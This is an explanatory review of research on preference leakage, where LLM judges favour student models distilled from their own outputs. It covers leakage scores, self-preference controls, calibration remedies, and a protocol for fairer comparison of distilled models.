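Li, Sun and colleagues ran the experiment with several judges in *Preference Leakage* (2025, revised for ICLR 2026). They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection. They then fine-tuned separate copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B on each teacher's answers. Both students were base models, so no earlier instruction tuning could have given them another teacher's style.

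Two students with the same base model then answered the questions in AlpacaEval 2 and in Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult questions. Both teachers judged each pair of answers. If GPT-4o's student wrote better answers than Gemini's, both judges should favour it. Leakage would make each judge favour its own student.

Call the students A and B and their teachers a and b. Let $W_{Aa}$ be student A's win rate according to judge a, and let $\bar W_A$ be the average of A's win rates from the two judges. The preference leakage score is

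$$\text{PLS} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{Aa}-\bar W_A}{\bar W_A} + \frac{W_{Bb}-\bar W_B}{\bar W_B}\right)$$

Suppose each judge gives its own student 60%. Student A then gets 60% from its teacher and 40% from the other judge, for an average of 50%. Its teacher's figure is 10 points above that average, a relative difference of 20%. The same is true for student B, so the score is 20%.

In one published case, GPT-4o gave its own Mistral student a 55.1% win rate on AlpacaEval 2, while Gemini gave the same student 36.8%. The preference leakage score is 18.4%, close to the 18.3-point gap between the judges. The score equals the gap when the two students are evenly matched and there are no ties.

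The score doesn't show which judge is biased. If GPT-4o were fair and split its choices equally, while Gemini chose its own student 70% of the time, the score would be 20.8%, close to the result for two judges that favor their own students equally.

### When the score is high

The table gives Li and colleagues' scores in percent, averaged over Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2. They added Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a later experiment.

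| Teachers, which also judge | Mistral 7B students | Qwen2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6 | 27.9 |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4 | 21.9 |
| Gemini and Claude | 11.8 | 14.8 |
| GPT-4o and Claude | 10.4 | 11.7 |
| GPT-4o and Llama | –0.1 | 1.7 |
| Llama and Claude | –3.5 | 0.9 |

Every pair that includes Gemini has a clearly positive score. To find out which judge caused this, Li and colleagues had three people compare the students' answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions. Compared with the human choices, Gemini favored its own students most, followed by GPT-4o and then Llama. Gemini's bias could therefore account for much of the 23.6%.

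The near-zero result for GPT-4o and Llama could mean that neither judge favours its own student much, or that the two teachers write so similarly that a judge has little basis for preferring one student over the other.

A bootstrap test, which repeatedly resamples the questions, found that the Arena-Hard scores for GPT-4o with Gemini and for Llama with Gemini were significantly above zero. The exact values are less stable, since rewording the judges' prompt raised the Arena-Hard score for GPT-4o with Gemini from 28.7% to 38.7%.

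Li and colleagues then varied the relation between teacher and judge, using Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash.

| Relation or training method | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Each teacher judges | 23.6 |
| The judge's student teaches a new student, same instructions | 19.3 |
| The judge's student teaches a new student, different instructions | 22.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judge (same series as the teachers) | 8.9 |
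| GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro judge (older series) | 2.8 |
| Each teacher judges, after preference training | 5.2 |
| Each teacher judges, with its answers only as examples in the prompt | –2.7 |

In the second and third rows, the student was trained on the output of another student. Most of the effect remained, even though the judge wrote none of the text in the second student's training data. A model trained on OLMo 2's output could inherit GPT-4o's style in the same way.

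In the preference-training row, the students first learned from human-written demonstrations. Each teacher then only chose the better of two responses, and DPO trained the student on those choices. Leakage through choices was much weaker than leakage through text, at least after one round. In the last row, the base model saw four of a teacher's answers in its prompt but was not trained on them.

When Li and colleagues mixed the teacher's answers with human-written ones or with answers from other models, the score rose with the teacher's share, with no threshold below which it vanished. Smaller students generally had higher scores, though not consistently. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the scores were 31.1% for the 0.5B student, 35.4% for the 3B student and 27.9% for the 14B student. Li and colleagues suspect that small models mainly learn constantly recurring features such as format. Their explanation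 fits the Berkeley result that students copy a teacher's style long before its knowledge.

### Style without recognition

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* found that self-preference is stronger in models that are better at recognising their own text. Li and colleagues tested whether leakage works the same way by asking each judge which of two responses came from a model trained on its data. GPT-4o was right 52.0% of the time, Gemini 44.2% and Llama 29.8%. Guessing would give 50%, so none of the judges could do the task. (Llama's result is so far below chance that it may have noticed a difference and credited it to the wrong student.)

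The responses did contain enough information to identify the student that wrote them. BERT, a much smaller and older language model, picked the right one of the three students 82.4% of the time after training on other responses from the same students, compared with about 33% by chance. A judge can evidently favour a style without being able to identify its source, so asking a judge whether it recognises a response does not test for leakage.

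To find out which features mattered, Li and colleagues had Qwen3-8B rewrite the students' answers, removing one kind of feature at a time while trying to keep the meaning. They used Gemini 2.0 as a judge because Gemini 1.5 was no longer available.

| Answers | GPT-4o and Gemini (%) | Llama and Gemini (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.5 | 18.8 |
| Without the original style | 9.0 | 14.6 |
| Without the original format | 9.8 | 14.5 |
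| Without the original wording | 11.2 | 18.2 |

Removing style roughly halved the score for the first pair and had a smaller effect on the second. The experiment didn't test removing all three kinds of feature together. Rewriting also gives every answer some of Qwen's style and may change the answer's content, so the drop is good evidence that surface features contribute, but it doesn't reliably show how much.

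Leakage was lowest for mathematics questions and higher for programming and writing. Li and colleagues conclude that subjective questions produce more bias, but they end the same passage by calling leakage "more significant in objective questions". This is almost certainly a slip, since it contradicts their own results. Their grouping is also loose, because they count programming as subjective although most code can be tested automatically.

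### Remedies, and the leaderboard evidence

To test remedies, Li and colleagues used comparisons that people had already labelled, with GPT-4 as the judge and models such as Vicuna and Alpaca as its students. Their measure, error bias, is the rate at which the judge wrongly chooses its student's answer minus the rate at which it wrongly rejects it. For example, if people preferred another model's answer in 100 cases and GPT-4 chose the student's in 30 of them, the first rate is 30%. If people preferred the student's answer in another 100 cases and GPT-4 rejected it in 12, the second rate is 12% and the error bias is 18 percentage points. A judge that makes many mistakes, but at the same rate in both directions, has an error bias of zero.

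| Remedy | Error bias |
|---|---|
| None | 17.8 |
| A warning in the prompt against favouritism | 18.3 |
| Step-by-step reasoning before the verdict | 15.6 |
| Paraphrasing | 18.7 |
| One correction for all comparisons | 20.7 |
| A separate correction for each kind of comparison | 7.3 |

Only the last remedy, which Li and colleagues call contextual calibration, helped much. It estimates the bias from a held-out set of similar comparisons and adjusts the judge's verdict to correct for it, so a developer needs such a set before using it. Given the rewriting experiment, it is surprising that paraphrasing failed.

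It isn't clear how far this test measures leakage. The main text describes pairs in which one answer came from a student of GPT-4, but the appendix describes pairs of one answer from GPT-4 itself and one from a student. If the appendix is right, the error bias partly measures self-preference.

The evidence from real leaderboards is thin. Li and colleagues compared the rankings of 41 models on AlpacaEval 2 and on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), where humans vote. Three versions of Vicuna ranked on average 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2 than on LMArena, and GPT-4 Turbo, the AlpacaEval 2 judge, ranked one place higher. Li and colleagues conclude that leakage has an even larger effect than self-preference, based on a difference of a third of a place between three related models and one other.

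There is also little reason to expect strong leakage with Vicuna, because most of its training conversations were with ChatGPT rather than the judge, and judges from a different series had produced a score of only 2.8% in the controlled experiment. WizardLM, another student of ChatGPT, was among the 41 models but not in the average. The controlled experiments show that leakage can happen, but they do not measure its effect on any published ranking.

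### When the judge's favourite is better

A judge may prefer related text because it is good. A strong model writes strong answers, and its students inherit some of that quality, which a competent judge should recognize. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) examined this argument for self-preference using mathematics, multiple-choice and programming questions whose answers a program can check. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven others. They made each comparison twice, with the order of the answers reversed the second time.

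More accurate models preferred their own answers more often, with correlations of about 0.8, and this preference was usually justified. On MATH500, when exactly one of the two answers was correct and Qwen2.5-72B chose its own, that choice was correct 96.57% of the time. But when Qwen's answer was wrong and the other was right, Qwen still chose its own 86% of the time.

Both figures can be true because strong models are seldom wrong when the other model is right. Suppose a judge compares its own answers with another model's on 100 questions that only one of them answered correctly. The judge was right on 95 and votes for itself on 94 of those. It was wrong on the other five and votes for itself on four. Of its 98 votes for itself, 96% are justified, yet it chose its own answer in 80% of the cases where it was wrong.

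Even those bad votes needn't be favouritism. A model that can't solve a problem may also be unable to recognise the solution. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore replaced the judge's inferior answer with an equally inferior one from another model. If the judge votes for that answer just as often, it has no special liking for its own. Their results on AlpacaEval, with other models supplying the correct verdicts, include these:

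| Judge | Vote for its own inferior answer (%) | Excess over another model's inferior answer (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 48.7 | –0.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.6 | 4.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 24.9 | 9.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 22.3 | 11.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 43.5 | 22.9 |

The control removed all of the smallest model's apparent self-preference and about half of the 32B model's. Among these Qwen models, the larger ones made fewer bad votes for themselves, but a larger share of those votes depended on who had written the answer. The overall effect is less clear because the paper's introduction attributes 89.6% of measured self-preference to the judge's uncertainty, while its abstract seems to give the same percentage for the part that remained significant.

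Li and colleagues' design already addresses the simplest version of the quality argument, since both judges see the same two answers. But it doesn't show which judge is right. Gemini might favor a feature that it also taught its student, and readers might value that feature too. Human labels can settle this if the annotators don't know which model wrote each answer and have time to check the answers. Otherwise the labels can be unreliable, as they were with the Berkeley crowd workers. When answers are checkable, a program can grade them without relying on anyone's taste. On open-ended requests, where leakage is strongest, human labels are the only option.

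### Further tests in 2026

Research in 2026 supports the idea that judges favor related models, but the one study close to Li and colleagues' question found no leakage. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) collected 9,312 judgments from models in the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families. No model judged its own answers. For each family, they compared how much the family's own judge and the other three judges supported its answers.

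| Family of the answers | Support from the same family's judge (%) | Average support from the other judges (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0 | 54.4 |
| Gemma | 54.3 | 45.9 |
| Llama | 54.2 | 50.9 |
| Yi | 49.7 | 42.1 |

The gaps range from 3.4 to 8.4 points. Comparing judges in this way helps separate bias from answer quality. A simpler method, which compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, made Qwen look heavily biased and Yi almost fair because Qwen's answers were better and Yi's were worse.

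Adding human verdicts to the analysis did not shrink the effect. Awuni and colleagues traced much of it to familiarity. A judge gave each token of its own family's text about twice the probability it gave to other text, and accounting for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. Familiarity could also explain leakage, since distillation trains a student to write text to which its teacher assigns high probability. Awuni and colleagues didn't test this, and they distinguish their experiment from one on training data.

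*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), in contrast, found no significant family preference in any of three model families after subtracting human scores and the average rating from unrelated judges from each judge's ratings. The largest deviation was 0.035 standard deviations.

*RankJudge* (2026) describes a related problem with tests of the judges themselves. It ranks 21 models by how well they compare generated conversations. GPT-5.5 ranked second on conversations it had generated and seventh on those generated by Claude Opus 4.7. Opus ranked third on its own conversations, up from eleventh on GPT-5.5's. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first both times, and the other rankings barely changed.

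The study closest to the original question is *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), about an AI coach for dental hygiene. It had Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol judge two students trained on data that Claude had partly written. Leakage should have raised Claude's scores further above GPT's as the students' training sets grew from 1,000 examples to full size. No measure showed this in both students.

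That is evidence against leakage that grows with the data, but a weak test of whether leakage occurs at all. Both students had the same training data, so the researchers couldn't compare Claude's student with one trained by another teacher. A thousand examples may also be enough to teach a style, in which case the Claude judge could have favoured the students equally at every size.

### A protocol for comparing distilled models

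Awuni and colleagues' average family effect, 6.7 points, is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbours in a top-ten list from AlpacaEval 2. A developer comparing students of different teachers can reduce the risk of mistaking such an effect for quality by taking these steps:

1. List every model that wrote, rewrote or selected training data for the models under comparison, including their teachers' teachers where known.
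2. Exclude judges from all of those families. *CoEval* (2026) drops any judge that shares a vendor with the tested model, but that rule would still let GPT-4o judge a Qwen student trained on GPT-4o's answers. The rule has to cover the teachers too.
3. Keep the final judge out of development. Nahhas, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking*, used one judge for training and a judge from another family only for the final scores, never for tuning or for choosing between versions.
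4. Show each pair of answers in both orders and control for length. In Awuni and colleagues' panel, 55.4% of verdicts changed when the order did.
5. Use at least two judges from different families and publish their results separately, because an average would hide a disagreement like the one between GPT-4o and Gemini.
6. Have people label a random sample without knowing which model wrote which answer, and add tests with checkable answers.

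The human sample has to be fairly large. With 200 labelled pairs, split evenly between wins for each side, and a judge that errs about 20% of the time, the estimate of error bias has a margin of error of about 11 points, which is small enough to detect a bias of 18 points but not one of seven. Halving the margin takes 800 pairs. If a developer won't disclose what a model learned from, nobody can complete the first two steps, and the evaluation has to rely mostly on human labels and checkable tests.
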